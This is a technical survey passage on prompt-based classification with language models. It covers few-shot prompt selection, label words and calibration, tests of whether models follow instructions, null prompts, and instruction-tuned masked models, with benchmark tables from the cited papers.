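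### Choosing prompts with only a few labels

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that much of the published work on learning from a few examples had used many more labels than it counted. A typical paper trained on, say, 32 examples, but chose the prompt, training time and other settings by accuracy on a large set of other labelled examples. They call this "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, where every decision must be made using only the few examples. They mention the PET paper among those that claim to have chosen settings without extra labelled examples, but doubt that anyone could design such an elaborate method without them.

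To find out how much the extra labels matter, they went back to the LAMA facts, without the questions that Poerner and colleagues had removed for their revealing names. They had up to 16 prompts per relation, from LAMA and LPAQA, and five labelled facts to choose with. The models were nine left-to-right ones, from a small version of GPT-2 to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. These models read the labelled facts as part of the prompt, with no change to their weights. One way to choose is cross-validation, which tests the prompt on each labelled example in turn while the model sees the others:

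CV = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other N − 1 examples), with the sum running over the N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ)

The first method selects the prompt with the lowest value. A second method, based on the minimum description length principle, shows the model only the examples that come earlier in the list.

Neither method worked well. The prompts they selected were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation picked a better-than-average prompt only about 56 percent of the time. In about 27 percent of cases, selection lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Using up to 40 labelled examples instead of five did not consistently improve the results.

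The gap to the best prompt is probably somewhat overstated. Perez and colleagues measured accuracy on 120 questions per relation and apparently used the same questions to identify the best prompt and to score it. With so few questions, luck will usually have raised the top score among a dozen prompts a little. This doesn't affect the comparison with the average prompt, which is already unfavorable.

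Perez and colleagues also tested a masked model, ADAPET, but they examined the choice of training settings rather than prompts. ADAPET is a descendant of PET built on ALBERT, a relative of BERT. Its developers had used accuracy on labelled validation examples to choose when to stop training and what share of words to mask. Perez and colleagues repeated the choice among 16 combinations of these settings, using only 32 labelled examples for each of the eight tasks in the standard SuperGLUE collection.

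| How they chose the settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination on the validation examples | 77.2 |
| At random | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |

Choosing with the few examples gave slightly worse results than choosing at random. ADAPET's published score was 77.3, compared with 76.8 for iPET and 74.1 for PET, so its apparent progress over the older methods disappears without the validation examples. The comparison is a little unfair to ADAPET because Perez and colleagues also replaced its tuned prompts with the first one on each task's list.

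Some later work on masked models adopted stricter rules. *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting* (2022) cites Perez and colleagues as its reason for using a validation set no larger than the training set. This keeps the number of labels small but still doubles how many a user would need.

### Schick and Schütze's reply

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2022), Schick and Schütze accepted that nobody can reliably find the best pattern with a few labels, and tested whether finding it is necessary. They wrote 23 patterns each for AG's News, Yahoo and five-star Yelp. Some patterns were only a mask, some added punctuation or a few words, and some contained a full question followed by "Answer: [MASK]." They trained RoBERTa-base on 10 or 100 examples. On all three tests and with both amounts of data, patterns with a full question did best on average and bare masks did worst. PET, which combined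 all 23 patterns, did better than the best single pattern in every case.

PET also needed few good patterns. On average, four of the 23 patterns gave almost the same accuracy as the whole set. Schick and Schütze also started with three good patterns and added useless ones made of random tokens and random label words. Accuracy hardly changed, even after the useless patterns outnumbered the good ones.

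They then tested PET on RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each. The organisers keep the test answers secret so that nobody can tune on them. Schick and Schütze turned the official task descriptions into questions, such as "Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect (ADE)?", and used four combinations of pattern and label words per task, with ALBERT as the model. PET scored 69.6 on average. GPT-3, which is several orders of magnitude larger, scored 62.7, and people without special expertise scored 73.5.

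Schick and Schütze count seven of the 11 tasks as near-human, but the result on one of them means little because 49 of its 50 labelled examples had the same label, and PET gave that label to every unlabelled text. PET scored 49.3 on that task, and the human annotators scored 46.8, less than they would have by always choosing the most common label. On another task, which used social media posts, PET scored 48.3 and people scored 72.2. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that T-Few scored 75.8 on RAFT, ending PET's short-lived record and beating the human score for the first time.

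The RAFT result is good evidence that PET works on new tasks with 50 labels. It is not quite "true" few-shot learning as Perez and colleagues define it, because Schick and Schütze had learned from experiments on other tests which kinds of pattern and training settings work. Perez and colleagues put methods that draw on labels from other tasks in a separate category. This hardly matters in practice, because anyone who uses PET today can draw on the same experience. A more serious limitation, which Schick and Schütze acknowledge, is that a user can't know in advance how well PET will do on a new task.

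The reply also depends on training. Training with a few labels and many unlabelled texts makes the choice of pattern less important, but anyone who queries the unchanged model without labels still has to pick a pattern.

### Choosing a pattern without labels

Judgement alone is not a reliable way to pick a prompt. In *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, Orlanski (2022) tested 95 prompts on eight datasets with T0-3B, a text-generating model trained to follow prompts. On seven of the datasets, prompts written for a different task did better than those people had written for the task in question.

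Lu and colleagues choose a template without labels, on the idea that a template works well if it makes the input resemble the model's training text. They measure this resemblance by perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is. For a masked model and a text x of t tokens, perplexity is exp(−PLL(x)/t), where PLL is the pseudo-log-likelihood that Salazar and colleagues defined.

For each review, the program uses the template with the lowest average perplexity across its label words, so different reviews may get different templates. For example, the template "[MASK] pleased." has the label words "very" and "not". For the review "Such a bad movie!", the program computes the perplexity of "Very pleased. Such a bad movie!" and of "Not pleased. Such a bad movie!" and averages the two.

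Lu and colleagues compared choosing templates by perplexity with assigning them at random, on eight Chinese tests of sentiment and topic. With RoBERTa and hand-written templates, choosing by perplexity raised accuracy on all eight, by between 5 and 13 points. On online shopping comments, for example, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 85.1 percent. With BERT, accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points on seven tests and fell by 4 points on the eighth. The benefit was smaller in English. On AG's News, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.9 percent with BERT and from 36.9 to 42.3 percent with RoBERTa. On a set of film reviews, it rose by one point with BERT and fell by almost one point with RoBERTa.

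In four of the sentiment tests, the method chose the most accurate template only about 10 percent of the time, and the second most accurate about 60 percent. The gain comes largely from avoiding bad templates. The method almost never picked "[MASK] good" or "[MASK] ok", for example, which could not separate positive from negative comments. It works less well when a program has generated the templates, because these tend to be near-copies of each other with similar perplexities. Perplexity also favours longer texts, so Lu and colleagues had to keep their templates to about the same length.

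A selection method can't find a good template that isn't on its list. On a Chinese test that sorts apps by topic, Lu and colleagues got 55.9 percent by using perplexity to choose among generic templates such as "This belongs to [MASK]". An untrained version of PET got 75.3 percent with "This is a [MASK] app.", which its users had picked with labelled data. On the other seven tests, choosing by perplexity, which used no labels, did better than this version of PET.

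Another approach, from Liao, Zheng and Yang's *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022), is to apply all the candidate prompts to unlabelled texts, treat their combined answers as correct, and use those answers to choose a prompt. This should work if most of the prompts are reasonable and make different mistakes. If most of them share an error, this method will favour the prompts that make it.

### Finding labelled examples in ordinary text

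Van de Kar and colleagues use the patterns to search text instead of querying the model. A sentence that follows "was good." somewhere on the web is probably positive, and one that follows "was bad." is probably negative, so a simple text search can collect labelled examples without any human labelling. Their method works as follows:

1. A program searches about a tenth of C4, a large collection of web pages, for phrases made from the label words, and keeps the sentence next to each match. It collects up to 40,000 examples per label.
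2. RoBERTa-base classifies these examples by ordinary cloze prompting. Where its answer differs from the label that the search assigned, the program discards the 10 percent of cases in which RoBERTa is most confident.
3. The program trains RoBERTa-base with a new classification head on the rest.

They keep the sentence after the phrase but remove the phrase itself, because otherwise the classifier could succeed just by spotting the word "good". The mined data are rough; of 20 sentiment examples they checked by hand, 40 percent were neutral or only weakly positive or negative.

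Over 12 tests, cloze prompting averaged 56.6 percent with one label word per class and 63.2 percent with several, and mining averaged 72.0 percent. The averages by task type show that most of the gain is in one type.

| Method | Sentiment (5 tests) | Topic (3) | Entailment and similar (4) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, several label words | 81.7 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| Mining | 87.4 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 72.0 |
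| Training on each test's own labelled data | 94.2 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 |

Mining improves on prompting by 25 points for topics but by almost nothing for entailment, perhaps because a sentence that follows "Yes," or "However," on a web page often has a looser connection to the one before it than entailment or contradiction. Like iPET without labels, mining trains the model, so its 72.0 percent doesn't measure the unchanged RoBERTa. Unlike iPET, it needs no texts from the test's own training data. Van de Kar and colleagues also took more care than most to keep labels from influencing their decisions. They wrote their patterns without trying them out, used two of the tests during development and ran the other ten only at the end.

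Mining doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording either. The next table shows the average accuracy on the five sentiment tests for three choices of wording. Guessing would get 50 percent. The mining scores are for the method without its second step.

| Wording | Prompting | Mining |
|---|---|---|
| "[MASK] stars:" before the review, with "5" and "1" | 51.0 | 72.1 |
| "I [MASK] it." after the review, with "love" and "hate" | 73.1 | 85.5 |
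| "It is [MASK]." after the review, with "good" and "bad" | 78.1 | 72.0 |

Van de Kar and colleagues suggest that prompting works partly because the training text contains many passages that look like a completed pattern, such as a review followed by "It was great." That would explain why a model trained only to fill blanks can classify reviews. They recognise that this can't be the whole explanation, because the best wording for finding examples is not the best for prompting. For example, web pages contain enough star ratings next to reviews to train a classifier that scores 72.1 percent, but RoBERTa does no better than guessing when it has to fill in the number of stars itself.

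## Fifteen tasks with one model: what the label words and the instructions contribute

Schick and Schütze tried their patterns on star ratings, topics and entailment. Gao and colleagues wrote one prompt of the same kind for each of 15 English tasks, relying on intuition and formats from earlier papers. They used RoBERTa-large for every task and recorded how well it did before fine-tuning it. They also used two of the tasks, SST-2 and SNLI, to develop their training method, so the prompts for these two may be slightly better tuned than the rest.

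### One prompt per task

For reviews, the prompt adds "It was [MASK]." with the label words "great" and "terrible", as in the invented example. The five-grade version uses the same five words as Schick and Schütze. Two other tasks add "This is [MASK]." after the sentence, with the label words "subjective" and "objective" for telling opinion from fact, and "correct" and "incorrect" for judging grammar. For sorting questions by the kind of answer expected, the prompt starts with the blank and a colon, and the six label words include "Location", "Human" and "Number". In tasks with two sentences, the blank goes between them, and the label words are "Yes" and "No", plus "Maybe" if there is a third label.

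One task, STS-B, asks how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Gao and colleagues treat the two label words as the ends of the scale and let the probabilities from the restricted softmax decide where between them the answer falls:

y = 0 · q(No | x) + 5 · q(Yes | x)

The table gives accuracy in percent unless it names another measure. Correlations are multiplied by 100, and 0 means no relation between the model's answers and the right ones.

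| Test | Task | Always the most common label | Unchanged model | Trained with the blank, 16 examples per class | Ordinary training on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews: positive or negative | 50.9 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| MR | Film reviews: positive or negative | 50.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| CR | Product reviews: positive or negative | 50.0 | 79.5 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| MPQA | Short phrases: positive or negative | 50.0 | 67.6 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
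| SST-5 | Film reviews: five grades | 23.1 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 58.7 |
| TREC | Questions: six kinds of answer | 18.8 | 32.0 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| MNLI | Entailment, three labels | 32.7 | 50.8 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
| SNLI | Entailment, three labels | 33.8 | 49.5 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 52.7 | 51.3 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 49.5 | 50.8 | 64.5 | 93.3 |
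| Subj | Opinion or fact | 50.0 | 51.4 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
| MRPC (F1) | Do two sentences mean the same? | 81.2 | 61.9 | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| QQP (F1) | Do two questions mean the same? | 0.0 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| CoLA (correlation) | Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.0 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 62.6 |
| STS-B (correlation) | How similar are two sentences? | none | −3.2 | 71.0 | 91.9 |

Filling in a blank works well for telling positive reviews from negative ones. On the three two-label review datasets, the unchanged model scores only 10 to 11 points below a model trained on all the examples. It also beats ordinary training with a new classification head on 16 examples per class, which reaches 81.4 percent on SST-2, 76.9 on MR and 75.8 on CR. This fits what van de Kar and colleagues suggest, that prompts work where ordinary text contains similar passages.

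On five-grade reviews, question types and three-way entailment, the model scores 12 to 18 points above always guessing the most common label, but far below full training. Its MNLI score is 50.8 percent, compared with the 43.8 percent that Schick and Schütze got from their best pattern with the same model. Sentence order may be one reason for the difference. According to Gao and colleagues, the older patterns put the conclusion before the text that should support it, and reversing the two gave better results in their own training experiments.

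On the remaining tasks, the unchanged model does about as well as guessing, or worse. Its F1 on MRPC is 19 points below that of a program that always answers "Yes". On QQP, the model looks better than it should next to the 0.0 scored by a program that always gives the most common answer. Most QQP pairs differ in meaning, so that program never identifies a pair that means the same, and F1 counts only those pairs. A program that called every pair a match would also score far above zero.

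Several of these prompts are strange English. Many QNLI questions start with words like "who" or "when", and nobody answers such a question with "Yes" or "No". In RTE, "No" has to cover both contradictions and sentences that merely don't follow, although "No," is a natural link only for the contradictions. For CoLA, Gao and colleagues suggest that ungrammatical sentences are unlike anything in the model's training text. The label words may also be a problem, since "This is correct" usually means that a statement is true. CoLA is the only task where the cloze prompt clearly made learning harder. Even after training with 16 examples per class, the prompt reached a correlation of only 9.3, while a classification head reached 33.9.

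However, RoBERTa-large scored the grammatical sentence higher about 87 percent of the time in the test that Kauf and Ivanova used, so its correlation of 2.0 on CoLA reflects the question it was given more than its knowledge of English.

Gao and colleagues also put solved examples in front of the prompt without changing the weights, as people do with GPT-3. This raised RTE from 51.3 to 60.4 percent and product reviews from 79.5 to 87.4, but lowered the F1 on MRPC from 61.9 to 45.7. Gao and colleagues suspect that smaller models benefit little from examples in the prompt when their weights aren't updated.

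### Swapping "great" and "terrible"

Gao and colleagues kept the SST-2 template fixed and changed only the two label words to find out how much those words contribute. Each score is the average result of prompt-based fine-tuning on five random samples, each with 16 examples per class.

| Word for positive | Word for negative | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
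| good | bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat | dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog | cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible | great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| none (classification head) | none | 81.4 | 3.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy is higher when the label words match the meaning of the labels more closely. That is true of the two extremes, but "cat" and "dog" come within about a point of "great" and "terrible", so 32 examples are enough to teach the model an arbitrary code for sentiment. They say they don't know why RoBERTa does better with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative than with the reverse. With only five samples and a standard deviation above 5, that gap could be partly luck.

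The model depends much more on the label words before fine-tuning than after it. Swapping "great" and "terrible" without fine-tuning reverses every answer, so accuracy on SST-2 falls from 83.6 percent to 16.4 percent. The same swap lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy by less than 10 points.

Entailment accuracy is more sensitive to the choice of label words and template. On SNLI, the words "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" gave 77.2 percent accuracy after training, while assigning the same words to the wrong labels gave 60.6. Accuracy was 65.8 percent with the blank after both sentences instead of between them, and 62.9 with the two sentences swapped. Replacing the question mark with a full stop lowered accuracy by only one point.

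A program that searched for label words using labelled training examples found some sensible pairs, such as "irresistible" and "pathetic", but for SNLI it also chose "Hi" for entailment, "Watch" for neutral and "Worse" for contradiction. The best words it found did slightly better than the hand-picked ones on TREC and MRPC and slightly worse on SST-2 and SNLI. Since the model was then trained on the same examples, these results don't show that the words would work well with an unchanged model.

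### Words that win whatever the review

Even sensible label words can start from unequal positions. The log probability of a word w at the blank splits into two parts, where x is the text to classify and x₀ is an empty text in the same template:

log p(w | x) = log p(w | x₀) + log [p(w | x) / p(w | x₀)]

The first part is how likely the word is in that sentence regardless of the text, and the second is how much the text changes that likelihood. If one label word is much more common than the other after "It was", it can score higher for nearly every review.

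*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias in GPT-3. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict a topic more often if the topic's name was more frequent on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 ranked the reviews well but labeled far too many of them positive. It would have been right 94 percent of the time if "positive" had required a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5.

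Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Let p be the probabilities of the label words for the real text, normalized to add up to 1, and p₀ those for the empty input. The corrected scores are

s = W p + b, with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹ and b = 0

Since W is a diagonal matrix, this just divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input.

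For the invented review from the beginning, the model gave "great" a probability of 0.04 and "terrible" 0.0054, so the answer was "positive" with a probability of 0.88. Suppose that for an empty review it gives "great" 0.03 and "terrible" 0.002. Dividing by these values gives scores of 0.04 / 0.03 = 1.33 for "great" and 0.0054 / 0.002 = 2.7 for "terrible", which changes the answer to "negative". The empty review already had a "positive" probability of 0.03 / 0.032 = 0.94, and the real review lowered it to 0.88. With two labels, calibration is equivalent to moving the threshold for "positive", here from 0.5 to 0.94. It can't change the order in which the model ranks reviews from most to least positive.

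The next table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of two sizes of GPT-3 before and after calibration. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so the figures don't apply directly to masked models.

| Test | 2.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 44.7 → 63.2 | 43.9 → 73.9 |
| DBPedia | 36.0 → 38.7 | 22.0 → 59.7 |
| SST-2 | 57.2 → 71.4 | 71.6 → 75.8 |
| RTE | 44.8 → 49.5 | 57.8 → 57.8 |
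| LAMA | 14.0 → 22.7 | 23.5 → 30.1 |

On DBPedia, the larger model looks much worse than the smaller one in raw zero-shot scores, but it is 21 points ahead after calibration. For LAMA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject of the fact with "N/A", as in "N/A was born in". Xu and colleagues later did something similar when they subtracted the effect of a prompt with its subject masked.

The result depends somewhat on the empty input. On AG's News, accuracy rose from 48.5 percent to 64.5 with "N/A", 59.0 with "the" and 57.3 with "abc". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string because this did best on AG's News, at 66.5 percent. Choosing the inputs this way relied on the test's labels, which slightly helped their score on it, but they reused the same three inputs everywhere else.

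An input without content isn't always neutral, either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that pairs a question with an answer. If both are "N/A", the model gives "entailment" a higher probability because the two texts are identical. Dividing by that probability then adds a bias against entailment. Calibration is therefore least dependable on sentence-pair tasks, where the unchanged RoBERTa does worst and has the most to gain.

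### Competition between words for the same thing

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrive at nearly the same correction from a different problem. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" as an option, "Canada" had the higher probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each way of writing the right answer leaves less for the others, and a rare spelling gets very little.

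They score an answer y to a question x by how much the question raises the answer's probability:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | d)]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and d is a short phrase that indicates the kind of answer expected without giving the question. For "The bar closed because", d is "because". GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to the continuation "it was crowded" than to "it was 3 AM". Dividing each probability by the probability of the same answer after "because" alone reverses the ranking, so the sensible reason, "it was 3 AM", scores higher.

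Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their corrected score was the best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5 to 80.0 percent on SST-2, but lowered it from 64.2 to 57.4 percent on AG's News.

It is less certain that competition is the cause. To remove it, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test of causes and effects, putting each option first and having the model score the same ending after it. They write that plain probability does better on the reversed test, but their figures show this for only four of the eight models. Three do worse, one stays the same, and the average gain is less than a point. On the original test, the correction gained more than that for most of the models. Part of its benefit may come from removing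 the advantage that common phrases start with.

The same problem occurs on a small scale when filling a blank in a review. The probability of a positive word can be split among "great", "good", "fun" and "wonderful", and a verbalizer with one word per label counts only the first. Dividing the label word's probability by its probability for an empty review corrects for this on average, but not for a particular review where "delicious" would be the natural word.

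### Many words for each label

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, addressed this by giving each label a long list of words. They also tested calibration on a masked model, the unchanged RoBERTa-large. For topics, they took related words from an online database, so that the list for politics includes "government", "diplomatic" and, less helpfully, "aristotle". For sentiment they used published lists of positive and negative words. The score of a label l is the average over its list V(l):

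s(l | x) = (1/|V(l)|) Σ p(w | P(x)) / p̄(w), with the sum running over the words w in V(l)

Here p̄(w) is the word's average probability at the blank over 200 unlabelled texts from the test's training data, which are used in place of "N/A". Hu and colleagues use the same texts to clean the lists. They drop words that the model rarely predicts, and words whose probability rises and falls with that of the other labels' names at least as closely as with that of their own label's name.

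The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four templates. Amazon and IMDB are sets of product and film reviews with two labels.

| Label words | AG's News | DBPedia | Yahoo | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per label | 75.1 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 80.2 | 86.4 |
| One per label, calibrated | 79.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Many, as collected | 55.5 | 64.5 | 42.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
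| Many, calibrated | 81.4 | 81.4 | 60.1 | 92.8 | 91.6 |
| Many, cleaned and calibrated | 84.8 | 82.2 | 61.6 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Calibration alone raises the average over the five tests from 70.7 to 79.0 percent, and adding the long lists raises it to 82.6. Calibration therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and for nearly all of it on the two sentiment tests. Without calibration, the long lists make topic classification worse, by almost 20 points on AG's News, probably because a few common words dominate a list's plain average and the label whose list contains them wins.

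Calibration also makes the choice of template less important. The reported spread of the scores shrank from 6.2 points to 0.7 on AG's News and from 8.8 to 1.6 on Amazon. Calibration therefore helps someone who has no labels for choosing a template more than someone who already has the best one. On IMDB, it raised the best template's score only from 92.0 to 93.7 percent.

Using real texts instead of "N/A" works best when the labels are about equally common, as they are in these tests. If nine out of ten of the 200 texts were positive, the average probability of "great" would be high because it was so often the right word, and dividing by that average would penalize correct answers. A user with an unsorted archive would have to label some of it to check the balance.

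Fine-grained scientific topics are a harder case. *SCIPROMPT* (You, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the lists from words to phrases and weighted each phrase by how close its meaning is to the topic. It used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to sort abstracts, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as a comparison.

| Method, without labelled examples | 7 topics | 53 topics | 19 disciplines | Average |
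|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, topic names only | 63.0 | 20.8 | 32.9 | 38.9 |
| SciBERT, word lists of Hu and colleagues | 41.5 | 20.8 | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| SciBERT, weighted phrases | 52.0 | 22.3 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 | 81.2 | 54.9 | 49.6 | 61.9 |

The weighted phrases help on the two larger sets of labels but lose 11 points on the smallest, so on average they do no better than the bare names of the topics. Without the weights, accuracy on the 53 topics drops from 22.3 to 6.2 percent, far below what the names alone achieve. On a further set of 21 recent topics in language processing, the weighted phrases beat the bare names by 6.7 points. The method also relies indirectly on labels, because You and colleagues chose the phrases with models they had trained on labelled sentence pairs from scientific papers.

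Long lists of label words matter much less when there are labelled examples to train on. With 20 examples per class, Hu and colleagues got 87.2 percent on AG's News with the lists and 86.5 percent with one word per label. Gao and colleagues also tried several words per label and found no significant gain.

### Does the model follow the instruction?

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used RTE to test whether a prompt like "Are we justified in saying that" works because the model understands it as an instruction. They wrote more than 30 templates, and to avoid cherry-picking they wrote all the ones they report before running the tests. Some describe the task properly. Others ask for a different task, insert an irrelevant sentence, or contain only the example's two sentences. The label words were "yes" and "no" throughout.

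Their main masked model was ALBERT, which they trained on 4 to 256 examples with each template. They also tested T0, the prompt-trained generative model that Orlanski later used, including T0++, the version trained on the most datasets. The table shows whether proper instructions did significantly better than each alternative, for ALBERT after training and for T0++ without any examples.

| Alternative to a proper instruction | Example | ALBERT, trained | T0++, no examples |
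|---|---|---|---|
| A related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" | better | better |
| An unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" | no difference | better |
| An irrelevant sentence | a remark on boiling bonito flakes for stock | no difference | better |
| No added text | the two sentences alone | better | better |

ALBERT learned just as fast with the template about bonito flakes as with a proper instruction. It did better with a template about sports news than with one about paraphrase, though paraphrase is much closer to the real task. A person would find both results absurd. But the templates did not all work equally well, so ALBERT's answers must have depended on them.

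The label words made a bigger difference. With the best instruction and 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points higher with "yes" for entailment and "no" for its absence than with those words reversed. In a similar test with the three-billion-parameter T0, a misleading template with "yes" and "no" often did much better than a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" worked clearly less well than "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Gao and colleagues' finding that "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by only about a point seems to conflict with this. But their task was sentiment, which is easier for RoBERTa to begin with, so the model had little to learn from the examples except which word stood for which label.

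Webson and Pavlick used few-shot training because the test doesn't work without it for most models. With no examples, every model they tried except T0 was only slightly better than guessing on RTE, as was RoBERTa-large in the table of 15 tasks. If proper and absurd instructions both give 51 percent, we can't tell from the scores whether the model doesn't understand the instruction or understands it but can't do the task.

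T0 can do the task without examples, so its results are more informative. T0++'s average accuracy differed between all the kinds of template, as one would expect if the model used the instruction. Yet it scored 78 percent when the instruction was to judge whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed that instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent. With a complaint about inflections in Middle English between the two sentences, T0++ still scored 72 percent. Its earlier training on many tasks probably made it likely to compare any two sentences, whatever text stood between them.

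Orlanski's results with swapped prompts support the same conclusion. On RTE, the smaller T0-3B, given no examples, had a median accuracy of 73.3 percent with prompts written for mathematics problems and 61.4 percent with RTE's own prompts. The format may be part of the reason, since prompts that list the possible answers generally did better than those that don't. Leaving out the prompt gave 59.6 percent on RTE and was not the best choice on any of Orlanski's eight datasets.

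### Prompts with no instruction at all

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) went further in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* and removed the template. Their "null prompts" contain only the input texts and a blank, and the user chooses only the label words and the order of the parts. They trained RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight tasks, with 16 examples per class for training and another 16 for deciding when to stop. The table shows average scores over the eight tasks, some measured by accuracy and others by F1.

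| Method | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Templates from Schick and Schütze | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Null prompts | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Classification head | 61.3 | 58.1 |

The template contributes two to four points on average, and most of the advantage over a classification head remains without it. The effect varies by task. For RoBERTa-large, removing the template lowered the score by 14 points on RTE and 9 on SST-2 but raised it by 8 on QNLI, where "Yes" and "No" had suited the task poorly. When Logan and colleagues removed the template and also replaced the label words with random tokens, prompt-based fine-tuning still significantly beat the classification head on three tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. Some of its success must therefore come from reusing the word-prediction head at a masked position, regardless of what the label words mean.

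They also wrote one template per task, without tuning it, and these templates were noticeably worse than Schick and Schütze's. Null prompts also won on more tasks than these new templates did. They suspect that Schick and Schütze's templates are better partly because large sets of labelled examples were used to choose them, though nobody documented how they were chosen.

Webson and Pavlick found that null prompts did much worse than other templates overall. But with a few null prompts that put the blank between the two sentences, ALBERT learned almost as fast as it did with the average instruction once it had 32 examples. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the position of the blank matters more than the words around it, as it did for Gao and colleagues on SNLI.

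Despite these experiments, the template still matters for an unchanged model. Logan and colleagues say the prompt loses its extreme importance only when the model is fine-tuned. Training can teach the model what the blank is for, whereas an unchanged model must infer this from the prompt alone. When they kept ALBERT's weights fixed and put solved examples in front of the prompt, it got 49.1 percent on SST-2, no better than guessing. After training, it got 93.2 percent with a template and 91.5 percent without one.

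Lu and colleagues classified Chinese shopping comments without training, and their results give clearer evidence of the template's effect. Two of their templates used the same label words, "very" and "not", but accuracy was 17 points higher with "pleased" after the blank than with "good". Neither template contains an instruction. "Very pleased" is a more common phrase to write next to a comment on a purchase, and Lu and colleagues found that the model gave the comments a higher probability with that phrase in front. Another template, an irrelevant one about colours, failed completely, but it also changed the label words to "yellow" and "green", so it's unclear which change caused the failure.

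## Masked models since 2025: training the blank to take instructions

Fine-tuning can teach a masked model what kind of word belongs in the blank, but it needs labelled examples of the task. Another option is to train the model once on many tasks, each with a written instruction and one blank, and then give it instructions for tasks it was not trained on. T0, the generative model that Webson and Pavlick tested, learned to follow prompts in a similar way. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, applied the idea to ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, and named the result ModernBERT-Large-Instruct.

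A model like this is zero-shot on a new task because it has had no labelled examples of that task. But it has been trained on millions of labelled examples of other tasks, so its scores can't be taken as a measure of what it learned from pretraining alone, the way LAMA scores were.

### One answer, one mask

The training data came from FLAN, a collection of 396 million examples from hundreds of datasets that researchers had already rewritten as instructions with answers. Clavié and colleagues kept only the examples whose answer is a single token, about 120 million. A masked model fills all its blanks in one pass, and they worried that several masks would bias it towards long answers. Most of the remaining examples came from a few large datasets, so they limited how many each dataset could contribute, which left 20 million. They also removed the tests they planned to use for evaluation.

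They call the training task answer-token prediction. In BERT's pretraining, the blanks fall at random. Here the program masks only the answer, and the model minimizes

L = −log p(a | x, [MASK])

where x is the instruction with its text and a is the answer token. The probability comes from the word-prediction head, as in pretraining, so the method adds no new output layer. In one training example, the text is a German passage about the Windows key, the question asks which language it is in, and the blank stands for the answer.

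The program puts an anchor token before each of these blanks. The anchor is one of the spare tokens in ModernBERT's vocabulary that pretraining never used, so it has no meaning at first. Because it precedes the answer in every example, the model can learn that the next position should hold an answer and not just any word that fits the text.

To use the trained model on a multiple-choice question, the user writes a short instruction, the question, the lettered options, and then the anchor and the mask. For the question about a side effect of creatine, the options include "B: gain in body mass", and the model only has to predict "B", so an answer can be any length even though the blank holds one token. Using letters also avoids a bias toward "great" over "terrible" just because "great" may be more common, though the model can still be biased toward one letter. However, the model has to connect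 each letter with the option beside it, and ordinary text gives it little training in this.

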